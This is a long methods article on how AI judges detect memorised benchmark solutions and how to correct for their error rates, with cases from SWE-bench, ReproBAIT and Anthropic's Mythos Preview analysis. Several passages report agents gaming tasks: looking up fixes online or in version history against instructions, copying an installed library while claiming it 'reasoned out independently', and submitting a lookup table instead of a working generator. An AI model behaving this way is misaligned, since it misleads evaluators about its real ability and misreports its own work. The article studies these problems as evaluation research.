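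2. A separate rule flags any patch that shares a substantial amount of comment text, word for word, with the gold patch.
3. Anthropic runs both detectors on every attempt by every model in the comparison.
4. If either detector flags any attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marks the problem as potentially memorised.
5. Anthropic removes the marked problems and recalculates all the models' scores.

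The auditor is instructed to look for code that matches the gold patch word for word where other approaches were possible, and for distinctively worded comments that also appear in the patch. It is also instructed to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce given the problem's constraints.

Anthropic repeats the removal step across the auditor's full range of thresholds. It describes its reference threshold of 0.7 as deliberately sensitive. TheCUTOFF is sensitive because a single score above 0.7, from any attempt by any model, is enough to remove a problem. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Claude Opus 4.6 at every threshold.

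Telling the judge to discount natural overlap addresses the main weakness of comparing patches, but it requires the judge to imagine what another programmer would have written. Anand's cross-family calibration of the partial-prompt test measured this overlap directly by giving the same prefixes to other models. A tester could do something similar by showing the judge patches from models that could not have seen the fix.

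A Claude auditor may also miss memorisation in the Claude models it assesses. If it memorised the same fixes, it might treat the gold patch as the obvious solution and discount matches that it should flag. Anthropic doesn't report a test for this.

The comment rule doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement, so it provides some protection. But it catches only patches with copied comments, and many short fixes have none.

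Anthropic seems to have kept the same procedure for its next models. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describe no changes to the procedure and refer readers back to the Mythos Preview card.

### How ReproBAIT's judge labelled 72 transcripts

Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, used a judge that reads transcripts. They asked coding agents to rebuild three AI tools used in biology:

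- ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein's sequence to fit a given structure
- RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures
- a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which they don't name

The agents received training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full paper. They could use the internet only to install software packages. Four models made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts.

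The code for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 is public, so an agent might have rebuilt those tools partly from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each transcript, labelling the evidence of recall as clear, suggestive or absent. A "clear" label required the agent to have accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. The judge was instructed to ignore standard design choices, mentions of the tool or its paper by name, and anything the agent could have found in the supplied material.

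The judge labelled 7 attempts as clear cases of memorisation and 17 as suggestive. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, 4 of 24 at RFdiffusion3 and 3 of 24 at the closed-source tool. All 7 clear cases were attempts at ProteinMPNN.

As a second check, Muthupandiyan and colleagues measured the share of each agent's code that exactly matched the original code in runs of at least 25 tokens. The table shows the results of both checks for ProteinMPNN, with three attempts per row. The last column gives the rebuilt tool's average score as a percentage of the original tool's score.

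| Model | Material supplied | Clear / suggestive / no evidence | Code in exact matches | Score relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Abstract | 2 / 1 / 0 | 6.3% | 101.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full paper | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.6% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Abstract | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full paper | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Abstract | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.1% | 87.1% |
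| Kimi K3 | Full paper | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2.7% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Abstract | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Full paper | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0.2% | 76.7% |

The clear labels agree fairly well with the code matches. Six of the seven clear labels are in the three rows where more than 1% of the code matched the original. The seventh is in the row for Kimi K3 with only the abstract, where almost no code matched.

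The suggestive labels don't correspond to code overlap. Twelve of the 17 went to Qwen3.8-2.4T, whose average overlap was at most 0.2% on both tools with public code. On RFdiffusion3, the judge flagged four of Qwen's six attempts and none of Kimi K3's, although Kimi's code had slightly more overlap.

Both checks could be right about Qwen. An agent may remember how a tool works and write new code for it, in which case the judge would flag the attempt but there would be no exact matches. Exact matching is also insensitive when an agent writes a lot of code, because a copied passage of 40 tokens makes up only 0.2% of a 20,000-token project. But the way Qwen writes its transcripts might also cause the judge to flag them wrongly.

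The closed-source tool gives some reason to doubt the judge's labels. The tool's code was never public, so the agents could not have memorised it, yet the judge flagged three attempts as memorised. All three were by Qwen with the full paper. Most likely, Qwen used details from the paper and the judge misclassified them as recall, despite its instructions. Qwen could instead have remembered the paper or online discussions of the tool from its training, but then we would expect some flags when agents received only the abstract, and there were none in 12 attempts.

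If all three flags were mistakes, the judge's false-positive rate was 12.5% across the 24 attempts at this tool, and 25% across those where agents had the paper. All three flags were for the same model, so these rates may not apply to others. They also cover only the "suggestive" label, because the judge labelled none of the attempts "clear".

Across all three tools, the judge flagged 14 of 36 attempts as memorised when the agent had the full paper and 10 of 36 when it had only the abstract. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think agents drew on details from the paper. If so, the judge sometimes counted supplied material as recall, although a difference of four attempts could easily be chance. Flags are better evidence of recall when the agent had only the abstract, because it had fewer other sources for the details.

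We also can't tell from the flags which agents succeeded because of memory. The judge flagged five of Qwen's six attempts at ProteinMPNN, and they scored lowest on average. With only the abstract, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 82% of the original tool's score without being flagged, so an agent can evidently rebuild much of this tool without detectable recall. Claude Opus 5 copied the most when it had only the abstract and scored best in that condition, but it scored better with the full paper, when it copied less.

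Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that there is moderate evidence that models memorised ProteinMPNN and little evidence that they memorised the other two tools. They acknowledge that the judge was a weaker model than the agents it assessed and could err in either direction. Their conclusion seems right to me only because it rests mostly on the clear labels and the matching code, which support each other.

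### Match the text without a judge

A program that compares text is far cheaper than an AI judge, and it always gives the same answer. In November 2025, a member of the SWE-bench team wrote a script to find leaderboard submissions that were suspiciously similar to the gold patches. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the comment lines that each patch adds.
2. Ignore any files that the gold patch doesn't edit.
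3. Split both patches into *hunks*, which are blocks of changed lines together with a few unchanged lines around them.
4. Count a match only if the submitted patch contains every hunk of the gold patch exactly.

Apart from one outlier, the submissions had these exact-match rates (SWE-bench Lite is a smaller selection of the items):

| Test set | Items | Average match rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
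| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6.7% | 0–13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 4% | 0–11.2% |
| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 2.45% | 0–4.05% |

The average on Verified amounts to about 34 identical fixes per submission. Some may be recalled and others may be short repairs that many programmers would write, but the script can't distinguish between the two.

The outlier, a submission called Honeycomb, matched 78.7% of the gold patches on Verified, far more than the share of problems it had solved. The submitted file contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. Of the 500 that belonged to Verified, only 16 (3.2%) matched. The other 1,736 were probably reference solutions that someone had included by accident. SWE-bench had scored only the correct 500, so the extra patches did not inflate Honeycomb's score.

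SWE-bench plans to question any submission with a match rate above 20%. That threshold should catch someone who submits the reference solutions, but it would miss a lot of memorisation. A model could reproduce 60 fixes exactly from memory, on top of the usual 34 matches, and still have a match rate below 19%.

The script deletes comments, which Anthropic's rule relies on. This helps the script find identical code even if the submitter changed the comments, but it also discards the text that could best show whether a match was a coincidence.

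Exact matching also misses a recalled fix if the model changes one line of it. A partial-overlap score can detect such copies. Shen and colleagues used DiffBLEU and treated a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. When they gave models only the vulnerable code and some surrounding definitions, an average of 11% of patches exceeded the threshold. The figure rose to 25% when agents could explore the whole project and run commands to check their work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 8.3% to 22.0%.

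Shen and colleagues see this as a sign that memorisation threatens benchmarks that use whole repositories. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same training in both cases. Seeing the rest of the project may have helped it recall the fix, but it would also have helped it write a correct patch, and correct patches for the same bug tend to be similar. Running both versions of the test on newly discovered bugs would show how much of the increase comes from better patches alone.

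*SWE Atlas* looks at the distribution of similarity scores instead of setting a threshold. If models were reciting solutions, many passing patches should score close to 1.0 and form a separate cluster. This is a good way to notice widespread copying, but a few memorised solutions would not form a visible cluster.

### Tell recall from lookup

The final patch looks the same whether the agent remembered the fix or found it online. In 57% of the 731 attempts that Cursor's judge examined, Claude Opus 4.8 found the accepted pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's version history for the later change that contained the fix. A judge that saw only the patches might have labelled most of this copying as memorised.

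A tester who compares only patches therefore needs to block these routes or check for lookups separately. Anthropic doesn't mention such a check in its account of its SWE-bench auditor.

An agent's commands can reveal that it looked up a solution. Jain describes one agent that requested the list of files in a pull request from GitHub, and another that displayed a later commit and applied it directly. *SWE Atlas* searched the commands of all its models for such lookups. Recall requires no command, so the judge has to infer it from the absence of another source. The judge should check the prompt, the repository, any installed software and everything else the agent read before it concludes that a distinctive detail came from training.

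One of Compagna's examples shows how easily a judge could get this wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 was working on Mako, a Python library for generating text from templates. A folder for test environments contained an installed copy of Mako with the complete working code. The agent printed the relevant function from that copy, then wrote that it confirmed the implementation the agent had "reasoned out independently". The transcript contained no earlier draft. The agent's final code matched the installed copy character for character, including a comment citing a numbered issue.

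A judge that saw only the patch would probably call this recall because of the comment, while one that accepted the agent's explanation would call it independent work. The agent's commands show that it looked up the solution, though it never used the web or the version history.

In Endor Labs' review, 137 of the 182 confirmed cases were recall and 6 involved solutions left in the workspace. Most of the others involved the web or version history. The proportions may differ on other benchmarks, because Endor Labs' prompt prohibited looking up fixes. The prompt also required agents to base their solutions entirely on their own reasoning, so Compagna counts recall as cheating, while accepting that programmers legitimately rely on memory in ordinary work. Whether or not recall is cheating, it makes the score weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a new problem.

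A judge that looks for recall may also miss other ways of avoiding the task. In all six attempts at RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a table of known protein structures instead of a working generator. ReproBAIT's judge correctly found no evidence of recall in any of them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the submitted structures with a public database.

Testers can also prevent lookups by removing the agent's tools. Anthropic did this when it tested Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and also turned off the model's extended reasoning. The model still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. In some long responses, it worked through the possibilities using general knowledge, so Anthropic looked separately at responses of at most 5,000 tokens. Of these, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper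 bound on memorisation.

Length is a useful clue, but it doesn't give a true upper bound. A model may reason for a long time and then recall the answer, as Mythos Preview seemed to do on the SWE-bench problem with the copied helper functions.

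## Measure how often the judge is wrong

A tester can measure a judge's error rates by running it on attempts already known to be memorised or clean, then counting the memorised ones it misses and the clean ones it flags. Anthropic, OpenAI and the ReproBAIT team have all used AI judges to detect memorisation, but none has published its judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate. Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose a judge for ReproBAIT because reading the transcripts by hand was much less feasible, and they warn against treating its labels as a bound on how much the agents memorised.

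### Where true labels can come from

The simplest test items are problems whose solutions the model can't have seen in training, and they reveal the judge's false positives. For SWE-bench, a tester could collect bugs that maintainers of the same projects fixed after the model's training data ended. The model attempts to fix each bug, the judge compares the attempt with the real fix, and any attempt it flags as memorised is a false positive.

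A recent date doesn't guarantee that an item is clean, though. Anand notes that MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest. Clean sets also tend to be small, like the 60 AIME problems, so they give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate.

Clean items can't be used to measure how often the judge misses memorised solutions. To measure that, a researcher can train a model on known solutions and check how many of its attempts the judge flags. The researcher also needs a copy of the model that wasn't trained on those solutions for comparison, because a model may solve a problem without relying on memory even if the solution was in its training data. The planted cases may also be easier to detect than real ones. A model trained on a hundred identical copies of a fix may recite it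 with the comments intact, while a commercial model whose training data contained the fix in scattered places may reproduce only its logic. Outsiders can't add anything to a commercial model's original training data, so they have to experiment on open models, which are usually smaller.

Researchers don't need to plant solutions if a model's training data is public, because they can search the data instead, but the labels then depend on how they search. When Anand searched OLMo 2's training data for passages of 25 words instead of 15, the share of MATH-500 problems found there fell from 53% to 35%. The second search also covered fewer problems, since many are too short to contain a 25-word passage. A match shows only that the model was exposed to the passage, which it may not have memorised.

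The last source is human reviewers. They can spot a judge's careless mistakes, such as treating a detail as recalled when the agent had read it in a file. But they can't check what the model trained on, just as the experts in Golchin and Surdeanu's study couldn't, so they may make the same mistake as the judge and take an obvious fix for a memorised one. High agreement with humans is therefore weaker evidence than a low flag rate on clean items.

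### A test that runs the code

Meeus and colleagues avoided some of these problems by running the code that two versions of each model wrote, one from before a late stage of training and one from after it. They wanted to find *functional memorisation*, in which a model reproduces what a piece of training code does but writes it differently. They used two sizes of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The test works like this:

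1. Take a function from the late-stage training data. Give both versions of the model its opening line, which contains its name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of the code before it.
2. Have both versions write the rest of the function.
3. Have a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, devise ten sets of inputs, run the original and both new functions on them, and compare everything that can be observed from outside, including returned values, errors and changes to files.
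4. Count the function as functionally memorised if the later version's code behaves like the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier version's doesn't, and the later version's wording is not close to the original.

For the last condition, they required a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU is based on the short runs of tokens that two texts share. They selected functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, and tested up to 5,000 from each data set in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go.

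One of the functions calculates sales commissions in the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Given only the opening line, the later version of OLMo 3 named all three cities and gave the right rates for each sales band, but organised the code differently. Its code had a BLEU score of 0.26 and behaved like the original on 80% of the inputs. The earlier version made up flat rates for American cities.

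In the larger OLMo 3 model, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met all the conditions, depending on the data set. Comparing text would have missed 92% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and two thirds of the close textual matches it would have flagged didn't behave like the original.

Public bug fixes may be especially prone to this kind of memorisation. The functions that OLMo 3 reproduced in different wording had an average of 83 reworded near-duplicates in the Python training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A fix in a popular project can also spread in slightly different forms through copies of the project and older releases that receive the same fix.

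### How well a judge replaces the test

Running the code took two to five minutes per function, so Meeus and colleagues checked whether faster methods could replace it. They used 4,510 Python functions written by the later version of the larger OLMo 3 model, 89 of which behaved like the originals. Each method had to identify those 89 by comparing each function's code with the original's. The table shows the sensitivity of some of these methods at three false-positive rates.

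| Method | At 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (text) | 14.6% | 29.2% | 59.6% |
| CodeBLEU (text and code structure) | 14.6% | 33.7% | 59.6% |
| Nomic-Embed-Code (embeddings) | 11.4% | 30.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked about structure | 23.3% | 44.6% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked about meaning | 27.7% | 60.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked about behaviour | 15.6% | 58.2% | 77.5% |
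| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about structure | 20.0% | 36.8% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about meaning | 37.5% | 60.4% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about behaviour | 49.0% | 68.3% | 82.6% |

(An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can measure how similar two texts are.)

The AI judges beat every other kind of method, but their performance depended heavily on the instructions. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 37% of the matching functions when asked to compare grammatical structure and 68% when asked whether the two functions would produce the same results.

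Even the best judge would raise many false alarms at the 1% setting, because matches were rare. It would correctly flag about 61 of the 89 matching functions and wrongly flag about 44 others, for a precision of 58%. At the 0.1% setting, it would find about 44 of the matches and raise about four false alarms.

A judge that works well on one data set may do poorly on another. At a 1% false-positive rate on each data set, Llama 3.3 70B, when asked about behaviour, had a sensitivity of 58% on the Python functions in the table but only 24% on a second Python collection. Its sensitivity was 38% on Java, 36% on Go, 17% on C and 11% on Rust. A tester who kept the same threshold for every data set would probably see the false-positive rate change too.

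The 68% is the closest thing to a published sensitivity for a memorisation judge, but that judge only had to decide whether two functions do the same thing. A memorisation judge has a harder task because it must also decide whether a model that had never seen the solution would have written the same code. Meeus and colleagues determined that by running the earlier version. So we can't use 68% as the sensitivity of Anthropic's auditor, which may do better or worse.

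The labels in this study are also imperfect. In one case the later version of OLMo 3 copied, almost word for word, a function that looks up book ratings, but replaced a secret access key with a named variable. That change made the code behave differently on every input, so the execution test scored it zero, while the judge gave it 0.9 out of 1. If the judge flagged it, the flag counted as a false positive, although the model had plainly memorised the code. The earlier version isn't a perfect comparison either, because the later one had trained on much more than the functions in the test and may simply have become better at programming.

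### Long transcripts and stronger models

A judge that reads a whole transcript can miss much more than one that compares two short functions. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on conversations in which AI agents carried out transactions over many turns, and the judge detected about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. A memorised bug fix may be harder to notice than a failed transaction, because the agent's work can look entirely normal.

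Judges can also be oversensitive in some settings and accurate in others. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a judge to look for violations, such as breaches of confidentiality, by agents that store information from earlier tasks. On 252 cases about a registrar's office, the judge raised 58 false alarms and missed 2 violations. On 186 cases based on Enron emails, it raised 2 false alarms and missed none. The false alarms were concentrated in the synthetic data sets, where the judge tended to treat normal professional work as a violation. A memorisation judge could similarly mistake a project's standard coding conventions for recalled details.

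There is less evidence about what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. A judge that couldn't have solved the problem itself can't easily identify what a competent programmer would have written, so it might misclassify an unusual but well-reasoned solution as recalled. Nobody has published a test that varies the relative strength of the two models while holding the transcripts and the amount of memorisation fixed.

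### Correct the flagged share

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula can correct the share of items it flags. The flagged items consist of memorised items that the judge caught and clean items that it wrongly flagged. If the true memorised share is π, the judge's sensitivity is s and its false-positive rate is f, then

$$\text{flagged share} = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives

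$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen proposed it for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a benchmark's items, with a 3% false-positive rate and 60% sensitivity. The true share is (0.12 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or about 16%. If the sensitivity were only 40%, the same flags would imply a true share of about 24%.

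The correction estimates how many items the model memorised, but not which ones. In the first case, on a benchmark of 500 items, the model would have memorised about 79. The judge would have flagged 47 of those and 13 clean items, so removing the flagged items would leave the other 32 memorised items in the benchmark.

Sometimes a judge's misses and false flags nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of add-ons for AI agents as having security flaws. In a labelled sample, the classifier caught 52 of 63 flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. Correcting for both errors changes the share only to 26.5%, but at these error rates about one flag in six was wrong.

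The formula fails when the judge flags very few items. With a 3% false-positive rate and 2% of items flagged, it gives a negative share. If the judge flags nothing and its false-positive rate is zero, the formula gives zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* describes such a case, where an insensitive judge reported no defects, and concludes that this result gives no information about how many defects there were.

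### Small validation sets give wide intervals

In practice the tester has to estimate s and f from a limited number of labelled cases. If these are independent of one another and of the benchmark items, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\pi) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\text{flagged share}) + \pi^2\,\text{Var}(s) + (1-\pi)^2\,\text{Var}(f)}{(s-f)^2}$$

The next table applies this formula to the example of 500 items with 12% flagged and a 3% false-positive rate. It gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the true memorised share.

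| Labelled cases used to estimate the error rates | If sensitivity is 60% | If sensitivity is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates known exactly | 11–21% | 17–32% |
| 500 memorised and 1,000 clean | 10–21% | 16–33% |
| 50 memorised and 100 clean | 8–24% | 11–38% |

With the smaller validation set and 40% sensitivity, the tester can't tell whether the model memorised a tenth of the benchmark or more than a third.

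Because the correction divides by s − f, a weaker judge magnifies errors in the flagged share. When s − f is 0.57, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the corrected estimate by about 1.8 points. When s − f is 0.37, the shift is 2.7 points. When memorisation is rare, the false-positive rate needs a more precise estimate than the sensitivity does. Fortunately, the false-positive rate is measured on clean cases, which are easier to find.

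These intervals are too narrow if the labelled cases are related. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it used a judge to decide whether pairs of reviewers had made the same point about a scientific paper. It repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers rather than single pairs and drawing new values for the judge's error rates. A benchmark tester could resample whole items with all their attempts, or whole projects, since so many SWE-bench Verified items come from Django.

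A different correction does less damage when the judge is poor. It starts from a random sample of the model's own attempts that people have labelled, and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

$$\pi \approx \text{labelled memorised share} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged share overall} - \text{flagged share in the labelled sample})$$

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose reviewers label 14% of a sample as memorised, and the judge flags 10% of that sample but 12% of all attempts. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 14% + 0.7 × (12% − 10%), or 15.4%. If the judge is useless, the best λ is near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the reviewers' labels. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this method, called PPI++, is more reliable than the older correction. But it needs true labels for ordinary attempts, which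 are the hardest to get for memorisation, and known-clean items and planted solutions can't replace them.

### Measure errors over all the attempts

Testers who discard an item if the judge flags any attempt at it need to know the judge's error rate per item. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of clean attempts and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 14% of clean items over 15 attempts each. In practice, though, mistakes tend to cluster on items whose fix is easy to guess, and sometimes on one model, as may have happened in ReproBAIT.

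The effect of clustering can be large. The following examples all have an average error rate of 1% per attempt, but they lead to very different results over 15 attempts:

| How the judge's mistakes are spread | Clean items flagged at least once |
|---|---|
| Every item has a 1% chance of a flag on each attempt | 14.0% |
| A tenth of items have a 10% chance, the rest none | 7.9% |
| One item in 50 has a 50% chance, the rest none | 2.0% |
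| The judge flags one item in 100 every time, the rest never | 1.0% |

Sensitivity also rises with the number of attempts. A judge that catches 30% of memorised attempts would catch 99.5% of memorised items over 15 attempts if its errors were independent. But a model that reproduces only the logic of a fix may do so every time, so the judge may miss all 15.

Correcting the flagged share of items with an error rate per attempt is therefore a serious mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of attempts, and the model makes 15 attempts at each item. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will flag about 14% of the items in a completely clean benchmark at least once. A tester who finds 12% of items flagged, and corrects this with the 1% rate, will still think the model has memorised a good part of the benchmark. The safest approach is to run the full procedure on known-clean items, with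 the same models, number of attempts and rule for discarding items, and count how many it discards.

### Why one average error rate is not enough

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the benchmark as on the validation set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that error rates can differ from item to item, so a validation set chosen for convenience can give the wrong correction. It recommends drawing the validation cases by the same method as the main sample.

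On SWE-bench, the judge's false-positive rate probably depends on the length of the fix. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of clean attempts when the fix is short and 1% when it is long. If 39% of the benchmark's fixes are short, the average false-positive rate is 4.5%. A validation set of newer bugs might contain only 10% short fixes, which would give a rate of 1.9%. If the judge flags 12% of benchmark items and has 60% sensitivity, the true share of memorised items would be 13.5%, but a tester using the validation set's rate would report 17.4%. The tester can correct this by estimating the rate separately for short and long fixes, then weighting the results to match the benchmark.

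The judge will probably also wrongly flag a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones, because correct patches for a bug tend to resemble the gold patch. A validation set of very hard new bugs would contain few successes, so it could make the judge look more accurate than it is. The tester should report error rates for successful attempts separately, since only those attempts raise a model's score.

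Difficulty has a less predictable effect. Hard problems often allow several solutions, so a close match to the gold patch is better evidence of recall than on an easy problem. But a judge that doesn't understand the problem may miss that some constraints force a particular solution.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it marks, even on the same questions. Fiedler had two judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges decided whether each answer was correct, not whether the model had memorised it. Fiedler scored each judge by J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

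| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges did far worse on Gemma 3, which was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made Gemma 3 look clearly less accurate than Qwen. One pair of models isn't enough to show that judges generally do worse on stronger models, and in maths the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance.

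A memorisation judge may falsely flag a stronger model more often, because the model writes more correct patches. It may also miss more real recall, because a stronger model may be better at rewriting a fix it remembers. A tester should therefore measure the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each model before comparing the models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 3% for one model and 6% for another, the tester would need about 750 independent clean attempts from each.

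## Remove flagged problems and compare two models

Developers usually publish benchmark scores to show that a new model is better than an older one. If the new model may have memorised some solutions, a tester can remove every problem that a judge flags and compare the two models on the rest. But the memorised problems that the judge misses stay in the benchmark, so the new model can still score higher even if its lead comes entirely from memorisation.

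### Mythos Preview's lead before and after filtering

Anthropic made this kind of comparison in April 2026 to check whether memorisation explained Claude Mythos Preview's gains over Claude Opus 4.6. These are the scores before filtering, from Anthropic's system card:

| Benchmark | Problems in the analysis | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points |
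| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points |

If a problem was flagged for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic removed it for all three. Anthropic repeated the comparison for thresholds from 0 to 1.

At the reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't say which benchmark had the largest change. If it was Verified, the lead there fell from 13.1 points to 9.6. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, and cited similar gains on internal benchmarks that were not in any training data.

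However, as the threshold rises and flagged problems return to the benchmark, Mythos Preview's pass rate stays roughly level while the older models' pass rates fall. Anthropic notes in the card that we would expect this if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models could not solve.

To estimate how large this effect might be, we can assume that the full 3.5-point change happened on Verified and that Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed at 93.9%. Opus 4.6 would then have solved 84.3% of the unflagged problems. Given its overall score of 80.8%, it would have solved only about 40% of the flagged problems if the filter removed 8% of the benchmark, or 61% if it removed 15%. Mythos Preview would have solved about 94% of them, so it would have led by 33 to 53 points on the flagged problems and 9.6 points on the rest.

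### How much of a false lead survives

Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems. Model A solves 400 of them. Model B solves the same 400, plus 50 that it would have failed if it hadn't memorised the solutions. A scores 80% and B scores 90%, so B's entire 10-point lead comes from memorisation.

A judge now flags a share s of the 50 memorised problems (its sensitivity) and a share f of the other 450 (its false-positive rate), and the tester removes the flagged problems for both models. That leaves 450(1 − f) ordinary problems, on which A and B do equally well, and 50(1 − s) memorised problems, which only B solves. B's remaining lead is

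$$\text{false lead} = \frac{50(1-s)}{450(1-f)+50(1-s)}$$

With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter leaves 20 memorised problems and 427.5 others on average. The false lead is 20 / 447.5, or about 4.5 points. Other sensitivities give these results, with the false-positive rate still at 5%:

| Sensitivity | False lead after filtering |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 points |
| 5% | 10.0 points |
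| 30% | 7.6 points |
| 60% | 4.5 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 0 points |

The false-positive rate matters much less. At 60% sensitivity, raising it from 0% to 20% increases the remaining false lead only from 4.3 to 5.3 points. The lead grows because each wrongly removed problem makes the benchmark smaller, so each remaining memorised problem counts for more.

The filter reduces the false lead only if the judge flags memorised problems more often than ordinary ones. If the judge flags both at the same rate, the false lead stays at 10 points, and if it flags memorised problems less often, the false lead grows. This last case could happen if the model rewords the fixes it memorised, while many of its other fixes are so short that they match the gold patch anyway.

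### Dupree's simulation

K. Matthew Dupree argued on the blog Philosophical Hacker that Anthropic's analysis could make a memorised gain look genuine. Dupree simulated a model whose gains all come from memory and found that the model kept its lead at every threshold. According to *How good is Mythos?*, a 2026 comparison of Mythos with public benchmark trends, the simulation shows that a judge that is wrong only some of the time can consistently make memorised gains look genuine.

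Dupree posted the code on GitHub as kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*. It works like this:

1. Create 500 problems and give the older model an 80% chance of solving each one.
2. Give every problem a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9.
3. Let the newer model solve everything the older model solved, plus about half of the problems it failed. All of these extra solutions count as memorised.
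4. Raise the newer model's score on each memorised problem by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, with a maximum of 0.9. Leave its other scores the same as the older model's.
5. At each threshold, remove the problems with higher scores and calculate both pass rates.

As in the example above, the older model solves 400 problems on average and the newer one 450. The simulated judge is imperfect, but it tends to give memorised problems higher scores.

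The error is in the last step, where Dupree's code filters each model by its own scores, whereas Anthropic tested all its models on the same remaining problems. When the newer model's score on a memorised problem is above the threshold, the code removes the problem from that model's test but often leaves it in the older model's test, where it counts as a failure.

Filtering each model separately would preserve most of the false lead, even with a perfect judge. The judge would remove the 50 memorised problems for the newer model, which would then score 400 out of 450, or 88.9%. It would remove nothing for the older model, which would still score 400 out of 500, or 80%. The newer model would therefore still lead by 8.9 points.

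The next table recalculates the simulation's average results with a shared filter, which removes a problem for both models if either one's score is above the threshold:

| Threshold | Memorised problems removed | Other problems removed | Problems left | False lead, separate filters | False lead, shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 12% | 419 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
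| 0.7 | 68% | 24% | 360 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 47% | 245 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 71% | 134 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

(Single runs of the code can differ from these averages by a point or more. The "problems left" column gives the number for the shared filter.)

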